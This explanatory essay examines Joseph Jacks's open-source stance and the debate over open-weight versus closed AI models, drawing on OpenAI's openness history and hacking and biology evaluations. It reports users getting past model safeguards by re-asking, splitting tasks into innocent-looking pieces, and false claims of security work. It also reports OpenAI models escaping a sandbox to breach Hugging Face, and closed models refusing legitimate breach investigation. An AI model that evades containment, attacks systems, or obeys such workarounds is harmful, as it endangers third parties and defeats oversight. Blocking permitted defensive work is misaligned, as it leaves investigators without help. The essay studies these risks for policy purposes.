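# Joseph Jacks's Criticism of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Safety Case for Closed AI Models

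## Joseph Jacks and the dispute over closed AI models

Joseph Jacks is the founder and general partner of OSS Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in companies built on open-source software, meaning programs whose source code anyone may read, change and share. He also advocates for open source, and the firm now backs AI developers too. This places him on one side of a dispute over who should hold the most capable AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keep their best models on servers they control and sell access to them, citing safety as one reason. Their critics want models that the public can download, and some suspect that the companies use safety arguments to protect their business.

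### From Kubernetes to OSS Capital

Jacks came to investing from sales and product jobs at software companies. In Console's podcast interview *OSS & Investing* (2022), he says that he can code but does not call himself a developer. Buteau's *Lessons from Joseph Jacks*, a digest of Jacks's interviews and essays, says that an early job at Talend, a data-integration company, introduced him to the kind of business he would later fund. He later co-founded Kismatic, which sold tools and support for Kubernetes, an open-source system that began at Google and that spreads programs across many machines and keeps them running. He also helped organize the first KubeCon, the Kubernetes community's conference. Apprenda, another software company, bought Kismatic in 2016.

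OSS Capital grew out of a spreadsheet in which Jacks had for several years listed open-source companies with revenue of at least $100 million a year, or $25 million in a quarter. Many venture investors liked open source, but Jacks knew of no firm that invested in nothing else when he announced his own on October 1, 2018. When he appeared on The Changelog, a podcast for programmers, later that month, the list had about 37 companies; he said it had had six or seven four years earlier. By his count, sales and stock-market listings of such companies had already brought in more than $30 billion that year. Days later, IBM agreed to pay $34 billion for Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system. Buteau puts OSS Capital's first fund at $52 million and says it took nearly three years to raise, with almost all of the money arriving in the boom of 2021.

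The firm requires companies to depend on one or a few open-source projects "to justify their own existence". Using open-source tools is not enough, since nearly every software business does that. Companies may still keep some of their software closed, and Jacks favors a model called open core, in which the central program is free to all and the company sells closed additions, such as the security and monitoring features that large customers want. Buteau reports that OSS Capital asks for a right of consent before a portfolio company changes the license of its main project, so that the core stays open.

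### The thesis that open source wins

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that software is eating the world. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source software will eat everything in its path* (2018) reported Jacks's version, that open source will eat everything, including proprietary software.

Jacks reasons that open-source code spreads easily because it is free to copy and use, and that a larger crowd of users then finds faults and adds improvements. He told Console that open source is "just the best way to build digital technology". He answers the obvious investor objection, that nobody gets paid, by arguing that open source creates far more value than any single party can capture and that a small share is enough. In 2018 he guessed that between a fraction of 1% and 3–4% of an open-source project's users ever become paying customers, and that very large companies can live on that. He even called it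 wrong for open-source companies to try to stop cloud providers such as Amazon from profiting from their code, a position that some of the founders he hoped to fund would have disliked.

As evidence, he estimates that perhaps 80 or 90% of the code behind a typical application is open source. That figure supports a narrower claim than the slogan. Most software now depends on open source, but the product built on it, which earns the money, is often closed. Jacks partly concedes this in the Console interview, where he says that all software should eventually be open by default, that this is not necessary today, and that he is a happy iPhone user.

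Jacks made two other points in that interview that bear more directly on AI. He called Apple's advertising of the iPhone as a guarantee of privacy "a categorical lie", because customers cannot inspect what they are asked to rely on, and argued that it is always better to trust many people held to a high standard of transparency than a few held to a low one. He also accepted that, because open-source licenses may not discriminate among users or uses, the projects that transform industries are also "used by terrorists to kill people" and by governments to commit atrocities. He hoped that people would adopt open source without attaching ethics to it at all.

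That is a coherent position on databases and operating systems. Whether it applies to AI models depends on how much harm a model adds and whether a model resembles source code. Jacks has expressed doubts about the resemblance. He returned to the podcast for The Changelog's *Open is the way* (2024), which discussed Meta's release of its Llama 3.1 model "as 'open source'". Buteau reports that he argued there that such a release contains a different kind of artifact from source code, so the old vocabulary fits it badly.

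### His stake in open models

OSS Capital's AI holdings give Jacks a financial interest in the outcome. An October 2024 archived copy of the firm's homepage, *OSSC for an open future*, lists Stability AI (the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion) and the model developers Liquid AI and Nous Research among its portfolio companies.

Nous is the closest to the dispute. It publishes a family of models called Hermes, and the releases listed on Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page include versions built on Meta's Llama 2 and on Yi, a Chinese model. Much of its early work consisted of retraining models that larger companies had released, and a company that works this way needs others to keep publishing. OSS Capital and another investor, Distributed Global, led a $5.2 million seed round for Nous in January 2024, according to *on Jan 10, 2024, Nous Research raised $5.2 million*, an entry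 on CypherHunter, a site that tracks crypto fundraising. The homepage confirms the investment but not the leading role.

The value of Nous has since risen. Fortune (2025) reported a $50 million round, financed almost entirely by the crypto investor Paradigm, at a token valuation of $1 billion. Nous has a token because it uses a blockchain to help coordinate the training of its models. In July 2026 the company was finalizing a further raise of at least $75 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). Later rounds dilute early shareholders, and a valuation is not cash, but an investor from January 2024 still has a financial interest in the success of open models.

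The firm made a larger investment in Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token for supplying machine-learning work. Buteau reports that Jacks committed $25 million to it in January 2024, spread over grants, startups and long-term holdings. That is nearly half the size of OSS Capital's first fund. The homepage lists one partner who works only on Bittensor, and F4 Fund, an investment tracker, reports that the firm led a $10.5 million round in July 2025 for Manifold Labs, which builds computing infrastructure for the network.

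OSS Capital also invested in Extropic, which designs computer chips that use the random physical noise ordinary chips suppress. Extropic (2023) lists the firm among the backers of its $14.1 million seed round. Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum-computing engineer who posts on X as "Beff Jezos", founded the company. Hsu, in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, describes Verdon as the founder of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, and Fortune (2023) calls him one of its leaders. People in that movement believe the only ethical course is to advance technology almost regardless of the consequences, so they disagree with most arguments for holding AI back. The investment does not by itself show that Jacks agrees with Verdon's politics, and Jacks's share of the round is not public. It is still an odd fit for the firm's rule, since Extropic's announcement does not mention an open-source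 product.

Jacks's financial interest doesn't make his arguments wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more money at stake than he does, and he was advocating open source in 2018, years before these AI investments. A reader should allow for both sides' interests and judge each on its evidence.

### Models to download and models to rent

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, and a fairly short program that runs them. The weights start out random. Training feeds the model text and repeatedly adjusts each weight so that the model predicts the text a little better. By the end, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with the file, the program and enough hardware can run the model. They can also alter it by training it on their own examples. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

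An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, gives the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as examples. *Open-source AI*, in the strict sense, requires more than the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source for software, has written one for AI. According to Voss, a software blogger, it covers the code for training and running the model, the weights, and information about the training data. Young instead lists the training data itself as a requirement, and notes that some developers doubt whether anyone can feasibly distribute datasets of that size. Experts still disagree about which components a developer must publish, according to an international policy report that Nottingham quotes in *open-source / open-weight distinction*.

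Whether a model counts as open source depends on its license as well as on what is released. Meta published the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, with the code to run it, but the Open Source Initiative refused to call it open source because the license restricted commercial use. People often say "open source" when they mean open weights, and the difference affects Jacks's argument about trust. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Marcus points out in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that when a company releases only the weights, outsiders cannot check whether the training data included the answers to a benchmark, or how much of it was under copyright. They can test the model as much as they like, which customers of a closed model cannot do, but they cannot see how it was made.

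A *closed lab* is a developer that sells access to its best models but keeps their weights private. Customers use an app or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API). Through the API, the customer's software sends text to the lab's servers, which run the model and return its answer. The lab charges according to how much text is sent each way.

A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters can download an open-weight model or rent a closed one. If it downloads an open-weight model, it has to buy or rent the hardware and find someone to run it, but patients' records never have to leave its own machines. It can also fine-tune the model on its old letters and keep the same version for ten years. If it rents a closed model, it gets a stronger system with almost no setup, but the records go to another company's servers, and that company can change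 or retire the model, or raise the price.

The lab, by contrast, has more control when it rents out the model. It can watch for suspicious requests, close an account, and repair a fault for every customer overnight. Once people have downloaded the weights, the lab can rely only on its license, and it cannot see what the hospital or anyone else does with their copy. A user with modest skill can fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

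A government that discovers someone misusing the rented model can demand records or a shutdown from one company. With the downloaded model, it can prosecute the user, if it finds them, and order websites to stop hosting the file, but it cannot reach copies already on private disks or abroad. But the government's own agencies can also run the downloaded model on secure machines, test it without the developer's permission, and keep using it even if a foreign supplier cuts them off.

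### The charges and the reply

The two sides are fighting over those differences. Critics of the closed labs make three charges. The first is that OpenAI, despite its name, abandoned openness once its models became valuable. The second is that Anthropic's safety reason for keeping its weights private is unsound, because withholding them prevents less harm than the company supposes, or causes harm of its own by concentrating power. The third is that firms across the industry benefit from their own warnings about danger, since rules based on those warnings would burden competitors who give models away. Defenders of the closed labs reply that a lab can publish its weights later if the fears prove unfounded, but cannot recall them once they are published. They conclude that where the possible harm is grave, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to release.

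The principles Jacks sets out in interviews would support all three charges, especially his distrust of unaccountable vendors and his opposition to restricting a technology because some people abuse it. But he does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic in the long conversations of 2018 and 2022, so any criticism he has made of them by name has to come from elsewhere, mainly his posts on X.

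## What Jacks says, and OpenAI's record on openness

Jacks posts on X as @JosephJacks_, but little of what he has written there about OpenAI or Anthropic is recorded elsewhere. In the two archived threads that touch on the subject, he doesn't attack anyone. In February 2021 he relayed, without comment, a speaker's remark about OpenAI's cautious releases. In spring 2023 he wrote hopefully about what could come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

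His podcast interviews address the dispute more directly. Tom Edwards's episode *AI over-regulation will hold us back by CENTURIES* includes a seven-minute chapter with Jacks titled "OpenAI and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to serve its firms instead of the public. Edwards presents the episode title as Jacks's own words, so Jacks's opinion of heavy regulation is clear enough. The chapter heading is Edwards's, so it shows the topic but not what Jacks argued. They recorded the episode before May 2024, by which time OpenAI had gone more than four years without publishing the weights of a language model.

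In *Could Bittensor End Up Being the Only Crypto/AI Project That Matters?*, an episode of the crypto podcast Unchained, Jacks also discussed whether Bittensor, the blockchain network his firm backs, could reduce the dangers of AI.

### The argument, step by step

Jacks has defended several principles that count against OpenAI when combined. The steps marked "added" in the list below are not his, but the conclusion does not follow without them.

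1. Customers should not have to rely on technology that they cannot inspect. Jacks made this point about Apple's privacy advertising.
2. Many people working in the open deserve more trust than a few working in private.
3. A company that closes what it once offered openly can breach the trust of the community around it. Buteau gives this as Jacks's reason for wanting a say when a portfolio company changes its license.
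4. The prospect that some people will abuse a technology is no reason to restrict who may use it.
5. Added: these principles hold for AI models as well as for ordinary software.
6. Added: OpenAI attracted people with a promise of openness and then went back on it without a sufficient reason.

The conclusion is that OpenAI was wrong to stop publishing its best models.

Jacks's argument about software is harder to apply to AI models because he himself has doubts about comparing weights to source code. Publishing weights does not give customers the inspection he demanded of Apple, but it does give them control and the freedom to extend the model. According to Buteau, Jacks thinks both of these, along with inspection, draw users to open alternatives. Jacks has also objected to control by a single company before. When Kubernetes was young, he argued that independent community governance mattered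 for its growth and that Google should not keep it to itself.

Whether OpenAI went back on a promise is a question about its history, and OpenAI's own documents go a long way toward settling it.

Open-source programmers call this kind of reversal a rug pull, and Jacks's 2024 interview with The Changelog covered several. In a typical case, a company publishes its program under an open license, outsiders adopt and improve it, and the company then puts new versions under a license that keeps competitors out. HashiCorp did this in 2023 with Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers. The comparison with OpenAI holds only if OpenAI offered openness and others relied on the offer.

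### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever among its founders. They announced that they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole and that a nonprofit could pursue this without needing to make a financial return. They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world, but they did not commit to publishing every model. The certificate of incorporation was even looser, requiring OpenAI to seek to open-source its technology only "when applicable".

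In private, the founders had been discussing something more guarded. In June 2015, Altman emailed Musk a plan that later came out in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Musk accuses OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. Under the plan, a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide cases where the right use was unclear. This is far from open source and very close to what Jacks objects to, a few people asking everyone else to trust them.

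On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever went further and wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He was responding to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so fast that nobody can correct it. Sutskever argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He took the "open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, and thought it fine not to share the science. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

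OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 as part of its defense against Musk. The exchange helps the company because it dates from January 2016, when OpenAI had no product or revenue to protect. OpenAI therefore cannot have invented the safety argument for closing as an excuse after its models became valuable.

But Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term, for recruitment. Top researchers at the time could earn far more at Google or Facebook, and the chance to publish freely was one of the few things a nonprofit could offer them. Those who joined because of the public announcement could not have known that the founders already expected to withdraw some of that freedom. This part of the record most resembles a rug pull, but the resemblance is incomplete because OpenAI did not take over code that outsiders had written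 for it or withdraw anything it had released.

### From GPT-2 to paid access

In April 2018, OpenAI gave its first clear public notice that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. The notice was in its charter, a short statement of principles. Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI*, a history by an investment firm, notes that OpenAI also committed in the charter to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power".

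Ten months later OpenAI acted on the warning. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. In February 2019 OpenAI published a version with 124 million weights but held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

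Safety was the only reason OpenAI gave for delaying GPT-2's release, and its conduct fits that reason. It waited, looked for harm, and released the model when it found little. Many researchers thought at the time that the alarm was overblown, and the lack of visible harm afterward gave them no reason to change their minds. The episode is weak evidence about later models, though, because GPT-2 could do little that a determined spammer couldn't already do by hand.

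In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment and pay investors limited returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Contrary Research attributes the company's later course to its need for computing power. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, published a paper with OpenAI colleagues showing that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power grow. A laboratory that believed this had to raise billions of dollars, which is hard to do if anyone can copy its models for free.

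In June 2020 OpenAI began selling API access to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and publicly explained why it had not released the weights. The first reason it gave was revenue, which would pay for research, safety and policy work. It also argued that a model that large was of little use to anyone without expensive hardware, and that it could respond to misuse through an API but not once people had downloaded the model.

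The point about hardware was sound in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual precision, and the best AI chip on sale that summer held 40. But that reason would weaken as chips improved and engineers learned to get the same performance from smaller models. The argument about misuse could last longer. In September 2020, however, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to the underlying model. Giving one of the world's largest companies privileged access is hard to reconcile with the charter's line about concentrating power, and it didn't help outsiders who wanted to check how the model worked.

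A critic who accuses OpenAI of passing off a business decision as a safety measure has to account for this explanation, because the company listed the business reason first. The fairer complaint is that business and safety motives both favored the same decision, so outsiders could not tell how much safety influenced it.

### Altman's email to the board

In a private email in October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to create a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to release it soon, before "Stability or someone else" did. He wrote that such a release would deter other developers from publishing models of comparable strength, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a widely read blog on language models, reproduced the email after it came out in Musk v. Altman.

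"Stability" refers to Stability AI, which had published Stable Diffusion six weeks earlier. Jacks's firm, OSS Capital, has held a stake in Stability AI, the rival Altman hoped to get ahead of. The email is strong evidence for Jacks's case, although it may have become public too late to have influenced his opinion of OpenAI.

Part of the email can be read charitably. Someone worried about careless developers might meet the demand for open models with a carefully tested one, so that fewer people bother to release their own. The sentence about funding is harder to explain that way, because Altman does not mention safety in the passage and keeping investment from new companies is an ordinary commercial aim. He was also ready to give away roughly the capability that OpenAI had withheld two years earlier, partly because it could not be recalled once released. OpenAI may have learned from two years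 of running GPT-3 that the danger was small. That would be a good reason to release the model, but Altman did not cite it.

The email also complicates the critics' account, because Altman proposed using openness against competitors. A lab can have selfish reasons to publish weights and good reasons to withhold them, so neither choice proves much about its motives. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November but kept its language models closed.

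### GPT-4 and competition

OpenAI explained GPT-3's size and design in a detailed paper. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it disclosed nothing about the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models.

Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason for the moment, but that safety would become more important as models grew stronger. He also said OpenAI had simply been wrong to share so much in its early years, and that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Air Street Press' *The case for open source AI*, an essay from an investment firm that favors openness, described many leading labs that year as "markedly opposed to open source" and gave an OpenAI co-founder as the clearest example.

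Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, were harsher in 2023. They argued that OpenAI hid GPT-4's architecture because rivals could replicate it, not because of any existential risk. Sutskever's own ranking supports the claim that competition was the main motive, but not that it was the only one. The safety argument for hiding a design is that the details help more groups build something equally dangerous. This is weaker than the argument for withholding weights, because a design is useless to anyone who cannot afford to train the model, and those who can tend to be large companies and governments.

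The charge that OpenAI became less open to protect its business is largely correct for GPT-4, and one of the company's founders said so on the record.

The argument became louder after Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) describes the exchange that followed on X. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, was thinking of China when he asked Andreessen whether he would "open source the Manhattan Project". His comparison holds only if the models of 2024 were something like nuclear weapons. OpenAI plainly did not believe they were, since it offered a free version of ChatGPT to anyone with a web browser.

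In its public defense that March, OpenAI cited the 2016 email and the cost of the work. It wrote that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI and that Musk had known this. It said that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than a nonprofit could raise from donors, and that it was already making AI widely available by letting hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, many for free. That is a reasonable answer under Sutskever's definition of "open", but it does not meet Jacks's principles, because a free account lets people use the model on the company's terms without giving them a way to examine it or any protection if the company changes it.

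### The return to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at mathematics and programming. Days later a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was "not our current highest priority" (Willison, 2025).

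Critics usually quote the first half of Altman's statement. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the statement to the "DeepSeek shock". The timing makes that hard to doubt, but Altman gave no reason for his change of mind and did not say that the safety concerns had been mistaken. It is also unclear whether closing its models had helped OpenAI commercially. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* discussed whether the move away from openness had been unnecessary and perhaps even bad for the company's business.

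Altman announced an open model at the end of March. Fortune (2025) called it "a pretty big about-face" and the company's first open model since GPT-2. The claim about GPT-2 is true only of language models, because OpenAI kept releasing smaller systems of other kinds, including the speech-to-text model Whisper in September 2022. In July Altman postponed the release for more safety tests, saying that weights can't be taken back once they are released.

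OpenAI released the two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. The larger runs on a single high-end AI chip and the smaller on a good laptop. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking. It still fell short of o3, one of the company's closed models, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of open models that people could already download. OpenAI treated this result as a reason to release the models. Few developers of open models had tested the worst case so directly, and the effort suggests that the company's worry about irreversible release was sincere.

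OpenAI said it wanted to widen access for developers and for organizations with little money, and Altman spoke of an open AI stack built in the United States on democratic values. In its *Open Source* section, Fortune instead described American companies as "trying to catch up to China's AI boom" in one headline, and OpenAI as "still keeping its most valuable IP under wraps" in another. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, with closed weights.

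Siegler acknowledged that week, in *OpenAI Figures Out Their Path Back to "Open"*, that OpenAI was open again but "not entirely". OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under a standard open-source license, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them, so Jacks's objection to discriminating among users does not apply. It did not publish the training data, so the models are open-weight but not strictly open-source.

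OpenAI has kept this mixed policy since. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), a spokesperson said the company sees open source as part of "democratizing access". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, after first abstaining. Anthropic did not sign. It was not founded on a promise of openness, so a critic who faults it for keeping its weights private has to show that its safety reasons are wrong.

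## The misuse and proliferation case for withholding weights

Anthropic gave its reasons most directly in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting the ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied in a statement Anthropic published on July 27 that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing except the computing power needed to run them. His safety argument therefore applies only to models that could do serious harm, and it depends on such models existing now or soon.

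Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. He said open weights are irrelevant to this danger because a state could train its most dangerous model in secret. The case for withholding weights rests on what he called his secondary concern, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have goals their makers did not intend.

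### From release to harm

If a model makes it far easier to break into computer networks or turn a virus into a weapon, a closed lab can train it to refuse dangerous requests and screen the traffic on its servers. If the lab publishes the weights, it can't screen requests to copies that run elsewhere, users can train away the refusals, and the lab can't take the model back.

Amodei then argues that defenders may not be able to keep up. He is responding to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter that OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not. By his account, the signers assert that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might let someone quickly weaponize a pandemic virus using widely available materials,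 while a defense would take years to deploy.

Jacks accepts that terrorists will use open-source software, as everyone else does. But a free database doesn't make a terrorist much more dangerous, whereas Amodei is worried about a technology that might let a single user start a pandemic.

Amodei presented this as a worry rather than a finding, and said tests before release should decide the matter. He also allowed that developers may find ways to make open models safer. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, relies more heavily on that possibility. He argues that developers can leave certain branches of science out of the training data and still have a useful model. A user could try to supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, but a model can take in only so much text at once. Leaving out data works better for biology than for hacking, because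 a model has to learn how software fails in order to write good software.

### Tests of hacking skill

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested each model on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. A data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest would normally need someone with ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

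AISI also tested how far models could get in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and cost an estimated $46 a run, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. The result suggests that the user needs less skill than before, since the model planned and carried out the steps itself. But nobody was defending the network, so the test doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company.

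Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used well-known tricks to get around refusals. CAISI also gave it ten long tasks in building exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) without stating a bad purpose, and it refused none of them. CAISI added that someone running the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however good they are.

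Z.ai itself took the danger seriously with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced in August it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. It gave selected security partners access first. The stronger controls do not seem to have helped much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they conceded that the model's abilities can help defenders.

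*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports a comparison of the open model GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. In one set of tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If that comparison is fair, anyone can now download the kind of model Anthropic was worried about for free.

### Tests in biology

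The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI scored only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, so confident but wrong instructions would have counted as a dangerous answer.

Trials with people come closer to measuring how much a model adds to what a novice can already find online. In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The difference is large, but the trial didn't test lab work such as growing a virus, which is much harder than writing a plan.

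That summer, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without AI models. The tasks resembled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether the advantage was real.

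Together the two trials suggest that models in mid-2025 were better at helping novices plan than at giving them a trained biologist's practical lab skills. That is reassuring about the models of that time but less so about today's, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after both trials.

### Misuse on both sides

The best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involve a closed model. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work in that campaign. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking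 tasks and claiming to work for a security firm.

Keeping the weights private let Anthropic notice the intruders, close their accounts and warn the victims, though it did not prevent serious misuse. The company could also switch off a whole model. In June 2026 the US government objected to a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, in Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was but took the models offline within hours. About two weeks later the government allowed roughly 100 vetted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. No one could have switched off GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June, in the same way.

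Open models have a shorter record of misuse. A security consultant told Axios for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. That shows interest in misusing the model but doesn't show that anyone did damage with it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who advocates open models, pointed out on October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, that nobody had publicly blamed that model for a serious attack.

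By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. Security researchers had disclosed so many critical flaws that people were calling the month "Black October", and in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) he saw this as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialize. But a surge in disclosures doesn't necessarily mean more attacks, since defenders using AI can cause one as easily as criminals can.

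Counts of known misuse are biased in favor of open models because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Anthropic can read the logs when a criminal uses Claude, but no AI company has logs when the criminal runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server, and investigators may never learn which model was used. For this reason, Saxe expects in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private AI agents will transform much of the criminal economy. The lack of a known disaster is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but we can infer little from it about ordinary crime.

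Skeptics of Anthropic's warnings have made a similar argument about closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that they pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without leading to a catastrophe. That suggests Anthropic may have overstated the danger of the hacking skill itself. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 behind its own safeguards, so the launch did not test what happens when anyone can remove them.

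Sanfilippo is more worried about leaks than releases. A closed model is a few terabytes of data, and one person with access and bad intentions could copy it. He points out that developers usually test an open model before releasing it, and that by then companies have been selling similar abilities for some time. A stolen model might be far more capable and not yet fully tested. A small-scale leak happened in January 2024, when an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of a language model that the French company had not published. No theft of a leading American model's weights is publicly known, but the risk is a good reason to guard them closely. It is a weaker reason to publish them, since a leak is harmful for the same reasons that a release would be.

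Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights by using distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's answers. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. Selling access to a model instead of releasing its weights therefore slows proliferation but doesn't stop it. Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argued in June that advances in open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot.

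### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs the largest website for sharing open-weight models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent system carried out an entire attack on its servers in July 2026. The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's processing system. The AI system then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events.

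Hugging Face's staff first tried to read the log with closed models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Because the model ran locally, none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that "refused a large part of that work."

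On July 21 OpenAI said that its own models had caused the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that they had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

The breach gives critics of closed labs a strong example. One closed lab's models caused the damage, another's refused to help, and a Chinese open-weight model was used for the cleanup. Sanfilippo cites the breach as a sign that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a frontier lab, during tests of a new model or through an employee's mistake. He may well be right, since the labs have the strongest models and run them before anyone knows what they can do.

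But an accident in a lab does not make release safer. If OpenAI had published those weights, anyone could have repeated the attack on purpose. The breach shows that keeping weights private does not address an important danger, and that labs need much better containment.

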